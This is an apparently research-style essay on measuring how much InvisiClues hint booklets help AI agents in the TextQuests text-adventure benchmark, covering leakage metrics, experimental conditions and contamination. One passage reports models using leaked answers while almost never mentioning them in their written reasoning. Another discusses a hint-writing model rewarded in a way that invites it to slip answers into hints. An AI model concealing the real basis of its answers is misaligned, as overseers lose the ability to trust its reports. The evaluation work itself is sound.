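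In at least one case, the booklet is more useful than a walkthrough. A vault in *Spellbreaker* contains 12 cubes, one real and 11 fake, and no fixed list of commands would work because the real cube changes position each time the player enters. The JINDAK spell makes magical things glow, and the real cube glows either more or less brightly than the fakes. The player can put cubes in two piles and compare the glow, but has only three casts before the guards arrive. This is a version of a well-known puzzle about finding one odd coin with a balance.

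The booklet's answer has 17 tiers. The early ones explain the problem, and those from the ninth onwards give a complete procedure, listing the cubes to move at each step and the tier to turn to for each possible result. An agent with the booklet has to follow branching instructions and remember which pile was brighter, instead of solving a hard logic puzzle. Both abilities are worth testing, but success with the booklet is very little evidence that an agent could solve the puzzle without it.

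A defender of TextQuests could reply, with a lot of truth, that the booklets still leave out ordering, navigation and timing, which make the games long and difficult. The booklets rarely give routes between rooms, so an agent that has lost its way can need dozens of steps to follow an answer that begins "Go to the tower". They also do not describe the current state of the game. One *Wishbringer* answer is to say a secret word at the tower, but the booklet does not contain the word, and the agent has to get it from a pelican during the run.

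The reply is weaker for ordering and timing. The *Wishbringer* booklet ends with a table of the 34 actions that score points, roughly in the order of play, from entering the post office to putting the stone in the sculpture. The table omits the routes and many intermediate steps, but it is a usable plan for the whole game. According to the *Invisiclues Index*, the closing table in the *Zork I* booklet gives the locations of 19 treasures but no order for collecting them, and carries the instruction "Use only as a last resort". Both tables are part of the complete text, so an agent would have them from the start.

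When a puzzle depends on timing, many hints say when to act. To climb a mountain in *Spellbreaker*, the player has to start an avalanche and then freeze the falling rocks with a spell when they form "almost a continuous curtain". To get a stone idol to open its mouth wide enough, the player has to bring it to life, wait one turn and then cast a sleep spell. The agent still has to watch the game's output for the right moment, but it doesn't have to work out that timing matters.

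## Measuring how much of the solution a hint gives away

Sorting the *Wishbringer* hints into three groups shows how many name the decisive step, but it treats hints in the same group as equally revealing. A finer measure is how much a hint raises an agent's chance of taking the right step.

### Hint information in bits

Suppose that an agent takes the right step with probability *p* without a hint and with probability *q* after reading one. The hint has then supplied this many bits towards the step:

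$$\text{hint information} = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

A hint supplies one bit each time it doubles the agent's chance of completing the step. Raising that chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 multiplies it by 25, which is about 4.6 bits. Making the step certain would take about 5.6 bits, so this hint gives away 82% of the information the agent was missing and leaves one bit for the agent to supply.

Bits add up across tiers. If the first tier raises an agent's chance of doing the right thing from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 and the second raises it to 1 in 2, each supplies 2.3 bits. Bad advice has a negative value. If the *Wishbringer* joke about bribing the sinister woman with the magic stone cut that chance from 40% to 10%, its value would be −2 bits.

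The value depends on the agent as well as the hint. An agent that already takes the right step 98% of the time can gain at most 0.03 bits, however explicit the hint is. An agent that cannot understand the hint still takes the right step only 1 time in 50 and gains nothing. Both agents score about zero for opposite reasons, so the score means little unless *p* is reported with it.

An experimenter could use the saved positions in TextQuests to run an agent from just before a puzzle, 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. But successes without the hint may be rare, and two successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if the success rate with the hint, *q*, were known to be 50%, the hint could have supplied from 3 to 8 bits.

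If the agent never succeeds, the formula gives no finite answer, but the agent may still be able to do the task. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, selected 1,000 mathematics problems that a language model had failed in all 128 attempts. When the same model made 128 new attempts at each problem, it solved 19% of them at least once.

Starting from a saved position also has a drawback. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a reanalysis of an earlier agent evaluation, warns that prepared states may not represent the states an agent reaches by itself. An experimenter's saved game would probably have the right objects in the inventory and a short, tidy record. A hint may be easier to use in that state than at step 300 of a confused run.

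### Expert bits

The same unit can measure the help that a person gives during a task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this for tasks that their agents could not finish alone. As *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the model generates several possible continuations at each step, and the experimenters sort them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert then picks the first one on the list that seems likely to make progress. Picking number *i* counts as log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help.

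| Continuation picked | Cost in bits | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 3rd | 3.6 | 1 in 12 |
| 10th | 6.8 | 1 in 110 |

If an expert picks the first continuation in each of the first two steps of a three-step task and the third continuation in the last step, the total is 5.6 expert bits. Multiplying the implied probabilities gives an estimate that the agent would succeed alone 1 time in 48.

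Expert bits measure how much help an agent needed, and hint information measures how much help one hint supplied. The two measures could be combined. If an agent needed 25 expert bits to finish a game chapter without the booklet and 10 with it, the booklet would have replaced 15 bits of expert help.

However, Højmark and colleagues found that the estimated success rates were far too low. The method counts at least one bit per step, even when almost any continuation would do. If an agent gets each of 20 easy steps right 99% of the time, it finishes the task in 82% of runs, but the estimate can be no higher than 1 in a million. On a set of ten multi-step tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between the estimates and the agents' actual success rates. In text adventures, much of a run consists of walking between rooms, so a few hundred trivial commands would add a few hundred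 bits and far outweigh the bits counted for the puzzles.

They also tested a method in which experimenters divide a task into milestones, estimate the success rate for each one and multiply the results. It worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks, because the agents had found routes to the answer that the method left out.

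Hint information has the same weakness if it is calculated for one particular step, since several puzzles in the booklets have more than one solution. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle by route A in 10% of runs and by route B in 40%, and a hint about route A changes these to 90% and 5%. The hint supplied 3.2 bits towards route A, but the agent's overall success rate rose only from 50% to 95%, so the hint supplied 0.9 bits towards the solution.

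### Usable information

Standard information theory is no use for measuring how much a hint gives away, because it ignores how hard a message is to read. By its measure, the IF Archive's ciphered hint booklets contain exactly as much information as the plain-text ones, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decode them. But a model that cannot break the cipher gets no help from them.

Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with usable information, written *V*-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) defines it as the information that an input *X* includes about an outcome *Y* for a restricted family *V* of predictors, such as models of a certain type and size:

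$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here *H* is the average uncertainty, in bits, that the best predictor in the family has left, first with an empty input and then with *X*. Decoding a booklet can greatly increase the usable information for a model that could not have decoded it, even though decoding creates no new information. The same is true of a hint that states something the agent could in principle have worked out from the room descriptions.

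*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with $\mathcal{V}$-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh et al., 2021) uses this quantity to measure how hard a dataset is for a given kind of model. The more usable information the inputs contain about the answers, the easier the dataset. The paper also defines a pointwise version for single examples, which compares the probability that a predictor gives the right answer with and without the input. If both cases include the agent's situation and the only addition is the hint, this is the log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*) from the start of this section. The theory therefore supports the simple measure, as long as the reader is specified.

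An experimenter can also estimate *p* and *q* from the probabilities a model assigns to an answer, without counting runs. *Measuring Pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) does this with examples in the model's context window. This method avoids the problem of rare successes, but it suits questions with one fixed answer better than games. In a game, *cut rope*, *slice the rope* and *cut rope with knife* may all lower the boat, so the experimenter would have to add up the probabilities of all the commands that work.

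### Explanations that state the label

Neither measure distinguishes a hint that helps an agent reason from one that states the action, since both kinds of hint raise *q*. Researchers who study explanations have the same problem. Suppose a model labels a film review as negative and explains, "The review is negative because the writer disliked the film." The explanation lets a reader predict the label perfectly, but only because it contains the label.

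Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score for how much an explanation improves simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The score controls for explanations that directly leak the output. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes a related score, REV, which counts only the information an explanation adds to what the input and the label already provide.

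An experimenter could make a similar adjustment for hints by showing a model each hint without the game and asking what the player should type. If the model can name the action from the hint alone, the hint counts as leaking. The experimenter then calculates the gain separately for leaking hints and other hints. Suppose 60 leaking hints raise the success rate from 20% to 90%, and 40 others raise it from 20% to 35%. The overall gain is 48 percentage points, but the gain from hints that left something to work out is 15.

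The 15 points are the better evidence of reasoning over the booklet, but they may partly reflect differences in puzzle difficulty, because Infocom could have written vaguer hints for easier puzzles.

### Searching for the answer in the text

Benchmark builders often need to screen thousands of hints, so they use faster tests. The fastest is to search the hint for the answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) used a version that also catches partial copies. This test cut the answer into overlapping six-character pieces, ignored those that already appeared in the question, and calculated what share of the rest appeared in the text being checked. It rejected texts that scored above a threshold of 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the dataset.

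The invented boathouse puzzle can illustrate this test. Its answer, *cut rope with knife*, has 14 overlapping six-character pieces, counting spaces. The last column of the table gives the hint information for an agent that starts with a 1 in 50 chance of success, assuming that the cryptic hint raises that chance to 20% and the explicit ones raise it to 90%.

| Hint | Share of pieces found | Hint information (assumed) |
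|---|---|---|
| Sailors in a hurry don't bother with knots | 0.21 | 3.3 bits |
| Cut the rope with the knife from the galley | 0.50 | 5.5 bits |
| Sever the line using the blade from the galley | 0.00 | 5.5 bits |

The search correctly rejects the second hint but gives the third, which is just as explicit, the lowest score. The cryptic hint scores higher only because "with knots" happens to resemble "with knife". Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses paraphrases and text that narrows the possible answers without stating one. They also rejected texts with phrases such as "The final answer is". This filter catches a bare conclusion but can miss the same conclusion when it is reworded.

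Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a simple search for the answer in a hint's text misses. They had 41 people answer science questions with hints written by a language model, and asked them after each question whether the hints had given the answer away. When the search found the answer in a hint, the participants agreed 83% of the time that the hint gave it away. But the search found only 7.5% of the hints that they said gave the answer away. It missed plurals and related words, such as "volcanic" for "volcano". It also missed hints that identified the answer without naming it. For example, one question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and the hint said that the atom was the first element on the periodic table, which can only be hydrogen.

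Comparing meanings rather than characters should help with paraphrases. *WikiHint* (Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt, 2025), which presents a collection of 5,000 hints written by people, scores leakage by how similar in meaning each word of a hint is to the answer. The score barely changed between sources of hints, with averages between 0.22 and 0.24 for all 12 combinations of model and set-up. It would also miss the hydrogen hint if no single word in the hint were close in meaning to "hydrogen".

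### Asking another model

A language model can check whether a hint reveals the answer, and it should match "sever the line" to "cut the rope" even though the wording differs. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove hints that contained the answer or made the task trivial. The second criterion is broader, but whether a task is trivial depends on who is doing it.

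In Jangra and Muresan's study, a judge model found 18% of the hints that participants said gave the answer away, and the participants agreed with only 27% of its verdicts. One disagreement was over a hint for a question about the most abundant metal in the earth's crust. The hint asked for the main component of bauxite, a common ore. The judge model labelled it a giveaway, but the participant did not, perhaps because it gives away the answer only to someone who knows that bauxite is an ore of aluminium.

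These results are a poor reason to dismiss judge models for agent benchmarks, where the hints go to a language model that was very probably trained on text explaining what bauxite is. A judge model's assessment of a hint may be better than a person's in that setting. Jangra and Muresan also measured how much each hint improved a language model's answers, and found a slight negative correlation between that improvement and whether people found the hint informative. A hint's value to a person seems to be a poor guide to its value to a model, and vice versa.

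Another approach checks whether the answer can be derived from the text. Richter and colleagues gave a model the original question and the suspect text, and asked it to reconstruct the reference answer. This can catch hints that narrow the options to one, but anyone who can solve a problem can also derive the answer from a complete statement of it. In most of their datasets, the model reconstructed the answer less well from texts that had passed their filter than from the original, fully stated problems. A successful reconstruction is therefore evidence of leakage only if the same model fails without the hint.

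Mozafari and colleagues also used a convergence score, which measures how many wrong answers a hint rules out. A language model first lists candidate answers to the question, then checks which ones fit the hint. The hydrogen hint should score very well, since it rules out every other element. For a game, the candidates could be the actions available in the current room. A hint that left only one action would count as a giveaway even if it never named that action.

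The convergence score depends heavily on the model that computes it. Hints written by GPT-4 had an average convergence of 0.14 with a small Llama model as the scorer and 0.48 with a larger one. Mozafari and colleagues also tested whether convergence could pick the more helpful of two hints, as ranked by the people who wrote them, and it matched their ranking only 40.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The correlation with the writers' rankings was positive, so ties may have counted as errors, but the result is still weak. Convergence also assumes that the right answer is among the candidates. In a game, the hard part is often thinking of the action at all, and a hint that brings it to mind may rule out very little.

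### Two verdicts on the same hints

Labiad and colleagues' data let us compare a judge's verdict with a measurement in bits. They trained a small language model to write up to ten hints per mathematics problem for a larger model, and rewarded it when the larger model succeeded. This gave the small model an incentive to solve the problem itself and put the answer in a hint. To check for this, they gave a judge model the correct answer and asked whether each hint stated it. The judge flagged only 0.44% of the hints.

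On the same problems, hints raised the larger model's success rate on a single attempt from 0.23% to 2.18%. This is a gain of 3.2 bits, out of the 8.8 needed to reach 100%. Both figures are calculated from averages over 1,000 problems, and individual hints will have varied widely. Generic advice, such as breaking the problem into smaller parts, raised the rate only to 0.32%, a gain of about half a bit, so most of the help came from problem-specific information in the hints.

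Labiad and colleagues conclude that leaked answers can't explain the gains, and they are right about hints that state the answer. Even if every flagged hint had always led to a correct solution, that would account for 0.44 of the 1.95 percentage points gained. But they told the judge to pass hints that described only methods, reformulations or partial set-ups, so a hint that gave a whole derivation except its last line would have passed.

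The two verdicts are compatible. The hints gave away very little if the test is whether the model can complete a solution once it has an approach, but a good deal more if the test is whether it can find the approach. They also gave away much less to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another company, whose score rose only from 6.17% to 6.83%, or 0.15 bits, with hints from the same source. Some difference was to be expected, because Labiad and colleagues had chosen problems that were especially hard for the first model and trained the hint writer to help it.

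It is more useful to treat leakage as a matter of degree, and to say which ability it concerns, than to give a hint a yes-or-no label. Jangra and Muresan, for example, define a hint as something that leaves the chance of a correct answer below 100%, which would include a sentence that raises it from 2% to 99%.

Suppose the agent in the boathouse works out what to do in 2% of runs and, when it knows what to do, gets the knife and lowers the boat in 40%. It therefore succeeds in 0.8% of runs, which leaves it 7.0 bits short of certain success. Of these, 5.6 bits are for solving and 1.3 for execution. The final tier raises its chance of knowing what to do to 90%, which supplies 5.5 of the 5.6 bits for solving and none of the 1.3 for execution.

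## Separating finding a hint, interpreting it and carrying it out

The boathouse calculation could divide the missing bits between solving and execution only because it started with an assumed rate for each. With a real agent, an experimenter sees only scores and has to estimate those rates by changing what the agent reads. TextQuests changes only whether the booklet is in the context window, so separating the parts of the hint gain requires more experimental conditions.

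### Seven conditions

| Condition | What the agent reads | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No booklet | Only the game | Solve each puzzle and execute the solution |
| Another game's booklet | A booklet of equal length with no useful hints | The same, with more text to ignore |
| Booklet without final tiers | The right booklet, minus every line that states an action | Find the hint, work out what it implies, fit it to the game and execute |
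| Full booklet | The right booklet, complete | The same, but often with little to work out |
| Relevant entry only | The entry for the puzzle at hand | Fit the hint to the game and execute, sometimes after working it out |
| Walkthrough | Every command, in order | Execute |
| Quiz | The full booklet and written questions, but no game | Find hints and work out what they imply |

A quiz question could be "Which entry deals with a locked gate?" or "What should you type on top of the dam once the panel is active?"

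Some of these conditions are hard to build. For *Wishbringer*, the experimenter would have to remove every line that states an action, not just the last tier of each entry, because the booklet repeats many answers elsewhere and ends with a table of scoring actions.

Showing only the relevant entry also requires a script that tracks the game and chooses which entry applies. From being shown an entry, the agent can infer that the puzzle matters and may be solvable now, which it can't infer from the full booklet. But it doesn't see the warnings about later puzzles, such as the one about the pile of leaves. If those warnings matter enough, an agent could do better with the full booklet.

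Another game's booklet is a useful control because irrelevant text can lower a score. When Lee and colleagues added a random document to each problem in 11 datasets, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in TextQuests, fell from 77.8 to 70.8. Misleading text written to resemble the problem lowered it to 48.0. The *Zork II* booklet would therefore be a poor control for *Zork I*. Both games have a lamp and a sword, so an agent could easily mistake one game's hints for the other's. The booklet for a murder mystery such as *Deadline* would be safer.

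Phan and colleagues ran two of the seven conditions, no booklet and the full booklet. Lee and colleagues' training data has a related design, presenting questions alone, with a hint, with a distracting text and with both. However, it consists mostly of single questions, and they built it to train models to ignore distractions.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent's average progress score is 24 with no booklet, 22 with another game's booklet, 35 with the right booklet without its final tiers, 50 with the full booklet, 58 with the relevant entries and 80 with a walkthrough. The agent also answers 90% of the quiz questions correctly.

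| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Another game's booklet − no booklet | 22 − 24 = −2 | The effect of extra text |
| Without final tiers − another game's booklet | 35 − 22 = 13 | The gain from hints that leave something to work out |
| Full booklet − without final tiers | 50 − 35 = 15 | The further gain from stated actions |
| Relevant entry − full booklet | 58 − 50 = 8 | The cost of retrieval |
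| Walkthrough − relevant entry | 80 − 58 = 22 | The cost of interpretation and integration |
| Complete game − walkthrough | 100 − 80 = 20 | The cost of failures in execution |

TextQuests would report only the scores of 24 and 50, a gain of 26 points from hints. The extra conditions show that 15 points depend on lines that state the action, 13 come from hints that leave something to work out, and the extra text lowers the score by 2.

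The quiz score is a percentage of questions rather than checkpoints, so it can't be subtracted from the other scores. It can still help explain the 22-point gap between the relevant entries and the walkthrough. An agent that answers 90% of the questions usually understands the hints, so most of the gap probably reflects trouble with integration. If it had answered only 40%, interpretation would be the more likely problem.

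Detecting small differences takes repeated runs. If the difference between two 25-game averages varies by about 4 points, as estimated earlier, one run per condition could not reliably detect the 2-point effect of extra text, and would give only a rough estimate of the 8-point drop from retrieval. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point would take about 18 runs per condition.

The prompts must also be identical apart from the material under test. In *TALES*, a collection of 122 text-game tasks, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts from several benchmarks on ten cooking games. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% with a minimal prompt, 32% with a prompt that listed the forms a command can take, and 28% with prompts that gave both the command forms and rules of the game world. The 4-point drop is more likely due to chance, or to some other difference between prompts written by different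 teams, than to the rules themselves.

### Where subtraction fails

The differences in the table add up neatly, but the abilities they are meant to measure interact. An agent that fails to find a hint may solve the puzzle anyway, in which case poor retrieval doesn't lower its score. A good solver therefore appears better at retrieval than it is.

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle unaided with probability *s*, finds the right entry in the full booklet with probability *r*, and carries out a step it knows with probability *e*. If the entry always makes the step clear, its chances of completing the puzzle are:

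$$\text{No booklet} = es \qquad \text{Full booklet} = e\,[s + (1-s)r] \qquad \text{Relevant entry} = e$$

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, both find the right entry 75% of the time and carry out 80% of the steps they know. A solves 10% of the puzzles unaided and B solves 60%.

| Agent | No booklet | Full booklet | Relevant entry | Cost of retrieval by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
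| B | 48% | 72% | 80% | 8 points |

Subtraction makes A look more than twice as bad at retrieval as B, although they are equally good. The three equations give a better estimate:

$$r = \frac{\text{Full booklet} - \text{No booklet}}{\text{Relevant entry} - \text{No booklet}}$$

This is 54/72 for A and 24/32 for B, both 75%. The formula divides the gain from the full booklet by the gain the agent would have made if it had found every hint, so it still works if the agent sometimes misunderstands the entry, as long as it does so equally often in both conditions. With this third condition, an experimenter could test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than GPT-4.1 because it was better at finding hints, which can't be determined from two scores per model.

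The formula assumes that the agent attempts every puzzle. In a real game, an agent that fails one puzzle may never reach the next. Suppose agent A plays a game of five equally hard puzzles in sequence and stops at the first failure. Its expected progress is 1.7% with no booklet, 29.6% with the full booklet and 53.8% with the relevant entries. With these figures, the formula gives a retrieval rate of 54% instead of 75%, because missing a hint also keeps the agent from reaching later puzzles. Starting a separate trial from a saved position before each puzzle would avoid this, although prepared positions may be easier than the ones an agent reaches by playing.

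The abilities may also depend on each other, which is a harder problem. An agent that is wrong about its location will probably look up the wrong hint, so an integration error causes a retrieval error. The relevant-entry condition fixes the retrieval error but not the integration error, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to retrieval.

### Finding the hint

Many InvisiClues entries are easy to find. An agent standing at a grating can match the word "grating" to the question "How do I open the grating?" Hints are harder to find when they share no words with the situation. A hint about sailors and knots doesn't mention a boat or a rope, so a search for either word would miss it.

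NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) tests this harder kind of retrieval. A model has to answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long text, and the question and the sentence share almost no words. For instance, the sentence might be about a character who lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to France. The model can't find the answer by matching words, so it has to use the fact that the tower is in France.

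Small open models do badly on this test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% with a text of about 4,000 tokens to 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The shorter text is close to the length of a booklet, and the longer one is close to what a model in TextQuests read at an average step. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model handles word positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. The method shouldn't teach the model any geography, so some of the original failures probably came from not finding the sentence rather than not understanding it.

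The same paper includes a condition in which the experimenters mark the evidence in the text by hand. This would be a useful addition to the seven conditions. An agent given only the relevant entry has less to search and less to read, so its score may rise for either reason. Marking the entry inside the full booklet makes only the search easier, since the length stays the same.

A right answer does not prove that the model found the passage, since it may have guessed or remembered the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, therefore requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. One version also adds a sentence that contradicts common knowledge, such as one that places a landmark in the wrong country, which helps show whether a model is using the text or its memory. An experimenter could also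 have the agent in TextQuests cite the booklet entry behind each command.

Results for the leading models suggest that plain retrieval is no longer a serious obstacle. *LEAPS* (2026) tested them with inputs of 512,000 tokens, more than fifty times the length of a booklet, and found that they had roughly reached the top of existing recall tests. Harder questions still cause trouble. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier questions, but every model's score fell sharply as the questions got harder. Current models therefore probably lose little to retrieval failures when a booklet's hint names the object in front of the agent, but it is uncertain how much they lose when it does not.

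### Working out what it means

Even a very easy inference can remove most of a hint's value. The evidence comes from mathematics problems, where researchers can control exactly how much a hint leaves to work out. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash 100 problems from each of four datasets, three of mathematics and one of logic. Some prompts had no hint and others had a correct or an incorrect one. The hint either stated the answer outright or, for the mathematics problems, gave an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate. These are the results for AIME, a school mathematics competition, with correct hints that the prompt attributed to a professor:

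| Model | No hint | Answer stated | Expression with two operators | Expression with four operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 47.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 68.5% | 94.4% | 75.3% | 74.3% |

For both models, replacing the answer with a two-operator expression removed about three quarters of the gain. The arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, since it is far easier than the problems and expressions with four operators hardly did worse than those with two. The models may have been less willing to treat an expression as the answer. Interpreting a hint includes recognising what kind of help it offers, such as seeing that the line about sailors and knots is a hint to look for a knife and not a joke.

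The loss was smaller on the other mathematics datasets. On GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with large numbers, Gemini 2 Flash rose from 68% to 89% with stated answers and to 84% with two-operator expressions. Both models are old, and current ones probably lose less. The results are still a reason to run the condition without final tiers, because a model that benefits greatly from stated actions may benefit much less from hints that stop one step earlier.

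### Fitting it to the state of the game

Phan and colleagues' examples, the matchbook in *Zork I* and the cliff in *Wishbringer*, are failures of this type. Models looked for the matchbook in the Studio when it was in the Atlantis Room, so a hint to light something with a match would not have helped them. An agent stuck on the cliff would also struggle to follow an explicit hint about an object at the bottom.

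In both cases the information was in the context window, so these could also be called retrieval failures. But lines in the game record can go out of date, while lines in the booklet stay true throughout the game. For example, "you drop the matchbook" gives the matchbook's location only until the agent picks it up again or restores an earlier position. The agent has to combine several such lines and work out which still apply.

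LEAPS, which tests both skills, suggests that tracking a changing state through a long text is much harder than recall. On three of its datasets, the leading models often did no better than naive baselines, and some did worse. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored above 90% on recall with 128,000 tokens but had similar trouble with state tracking. A model may therefore be excellent at finding a hint in a booklet but poor at determining whether the hint applies to its current situation.

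An experimenter can also count integration errors directly instead of estimating them by subtraction. Cui and colleagues replay an agent's commands through the game and compare each one with the game's true state. Their program flags attempts to use an object that never existed, no longer exists or was left in another room by the agent. It would flag an attempt to pick up the matchbook in the Studio.

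The failure count combines these errors with failed commands that the agent keeps repeating, so it does not show how many failures came from losing track of the game. Even GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model, averaged 7.1 such failures in its first 100 steps on 54 games written for human players. The ten models with the highest scores on the full collection averaged between 7.7 and 11.6.

Because the same program tracks the true state, it could also show the agent on every turn where it is, what it has and where it left things. The agent would then have much less to integrate for itself. If its score with the full booklet rose a lot, it had understood the hints but lost track of the game.

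### Carrying out a known plan

The simplest test of execution is a game in TALES called Simon Says with memory. The agent receives a list of 10, 50 or 100 actions at the start and has to perform them in order. It earns a point for each correct action, and the game restarts if it makes a mistake. The agent has no puzzle to solve and only has to keep track of its place in the list.

Small error rates add up over a list this long. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time will complete 100 actions without a mistake only 37% of the time. Claude Fable 5 seems to do much better. It averaged 100.0 over 16 tasks, including six versions of Simon Says with memory. The limit was 100 steps, so one wrong action in either of the 100-action lists would have lowered this average to 99.9 at best. The model therefore got all 200 actions right, but it played each game only once, and an agent with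 an error rate as high as 1.5% could still do that by luck.

The older GPT-4.1 is more informative about TextQuests. It gained less than half as much from the booklets as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an inability to follow a list is unlikely to explain this. It averaged 92.6% on the same 16 tasks, losing about 118 points in total. Even if it lost all of those points on the six memory versions, it still averaged at least 80% on those versions.

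Across all the models, the average score on Simon Says correlates at 0.79 with the score on the whole of TALES. Part of this correlation arises because versions of the game make up nine of the 122 tasks, and part must come from stronger models being better at most things. Cui and colleagues sensibly use the game as an entry test and advise stopping there if a model fails, though passing doesn't show that a model is ready for text adventures.

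In a real game, unlike in Simon Says, the next line of a walkthrough may no longer apply because a fight went badly or a command needed different wording. The walkthrough for *Zork I* in TALES takes between 300 and 400 steps to reach the full score. An agent with 99% accuracy on each step would get through 350 steps without a mistake about 3% of the time, so it needs to be able to recover from mistakes.

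Models' ability to carry out a plan after a setback seems to have improved recently. Cui and colleagues describe earlier models starting a sequence of moves they remembered from training, then falling into loops after the first death or unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra recovered and followed the sequence to its end. However, the plan came from the model's training rather than its context window, and the comparison is based on reading records of play. Testing models with a walkthrough in the context window would be cleaner. For the vault in *Spellbreaker*, that walkthrough would need branches to cover the different ways the puzzle can unfold.

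Execution also depends on interface details unrelated to the games. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to type its commands as plain text, it continued past the first command and invented the game's replies in 478 of the 1,100 responses that Cui and colleagues checked. On matched games, its average peak score was 5.3% with plain text and 38.9% when it submitted each command through a tool. An experimenter who ran it only with and without a booklet might have concluded that it was bad at using hints. A low score with a walkthrough would have shown that the problem was execution.

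### Whether the written reasoning shows the route

TextQuests asks for a short piece of reasoning with every command, and reading it would be a much simpler way to tell whether the agent used the booklet. An agent that writes "the booklet says I need the wrench" presumably did. But when an agent fetches the wrench without mentioning the booklet, it is hard to know whether the hint influenced that choice.

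Silence turns out to be weak evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, and had another model check whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Some hints came from a professor, as in the AIME results above. Others looked like a leak, labelled as restricted data with a note to "remove this line before prompting the model". On the logic dataset, the leaked answers had a large effect that the models almost never acknowledged:

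| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, leaked answer | Mentioned the leak | Accuracy, professor's answer | Mentioned the professor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 87% | 2% | 77% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 69% | 1% | 54% | 17% |

Gemini 2 Flash gave 92 answers in the required format in each of the first two conditions. It got 38 right without the leak and 80 with it, but only two of the 92 answers given with the leak mentioned it. Most of the 42 extra correct answers must have come from the leak, even though the reasoning showed no sign of it.

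The prompt offers the hint booklet openly, so an agent has no reason to hide using it. This makes the professor's hints a closer comparison than a leak, but the models often failed to mention those hints too. On the three mathematics datasets, GPT-4o mentioned a correct answer from the professor in at most 4% of its responses, and Gemini 2 Flash in at most 11%.

The models mentioned hints more often when the hints were expressions. Gemini 2 Flash mentioned correct ones in 76% to 92% of its responses, depending on the dataset and the length of the expression. Only Gemini's rate was above 80% for two of the datasets, though Marioriyad and colleagues report this as a general result. GPT-4o's rate was between 7% and 39%. A model probably mentions an expression more often because it has to evaluate it, and does so partly in its written steps.

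The same is likely to happen with a booklet. An agent that puzzles over a cryptic hint will tend to write about it, while one that reads "You need the wrench" may get the wrench without mentioning the hint. Counting the hints an agent mentions would therefore overstate how much of the gain came from interpretation, because hints that directly state an action would often go unmentioned.

Models also mentioned hints more often when the hints were wrong. On GSM-Hard, Gemini 2 Flash mentioned the professor's answer in 11% of its responses when that answer was correct and in 63% when it was incorrect, perhaps because a wrong answer conflicted with the model's own working. The hints in a booklet are mostly right, so they would rarely cause such a conflict.

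These models predate the current generation, and the rates may have changed. Newer models' output does sometimes show how they reached a solution. For example, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary at the start of *Zork I* included a statement that it knew the walkthrough. But most companies no longer show their models' full reasoning, so an experimenter may have only a summary to read.

Changing the hint and watching what the agent does is more reliable than reading what it wrote. The experimenter could replace "You need the wrench" with "You need the screwdriver" in one copy of the booklet. An agent that takes the wrench to the dam with the original booklet and the screwdriver with the altered one is following the booklet. If the agent takes the wrench both times, it either found the answer in the game or already knew it.

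## Walkthroughs that models already remember

An agent that fetches the wrench even when the booklet mentions a screwdriver may have learned the answer before the run began. Baca's walkthrough for *Zork I* dates from 1994, and the IF Archive offers the InvisiClues booklets as plain text. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which very probably included both. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains the test material or its solutions. Because of it, a model may use memorized hints even in the No Clues condition.

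### How memory changes the hint gain

Contamination also makes the With Clues score harder to interpret, because a hint may only help a model retrieve a solution it learned in training.

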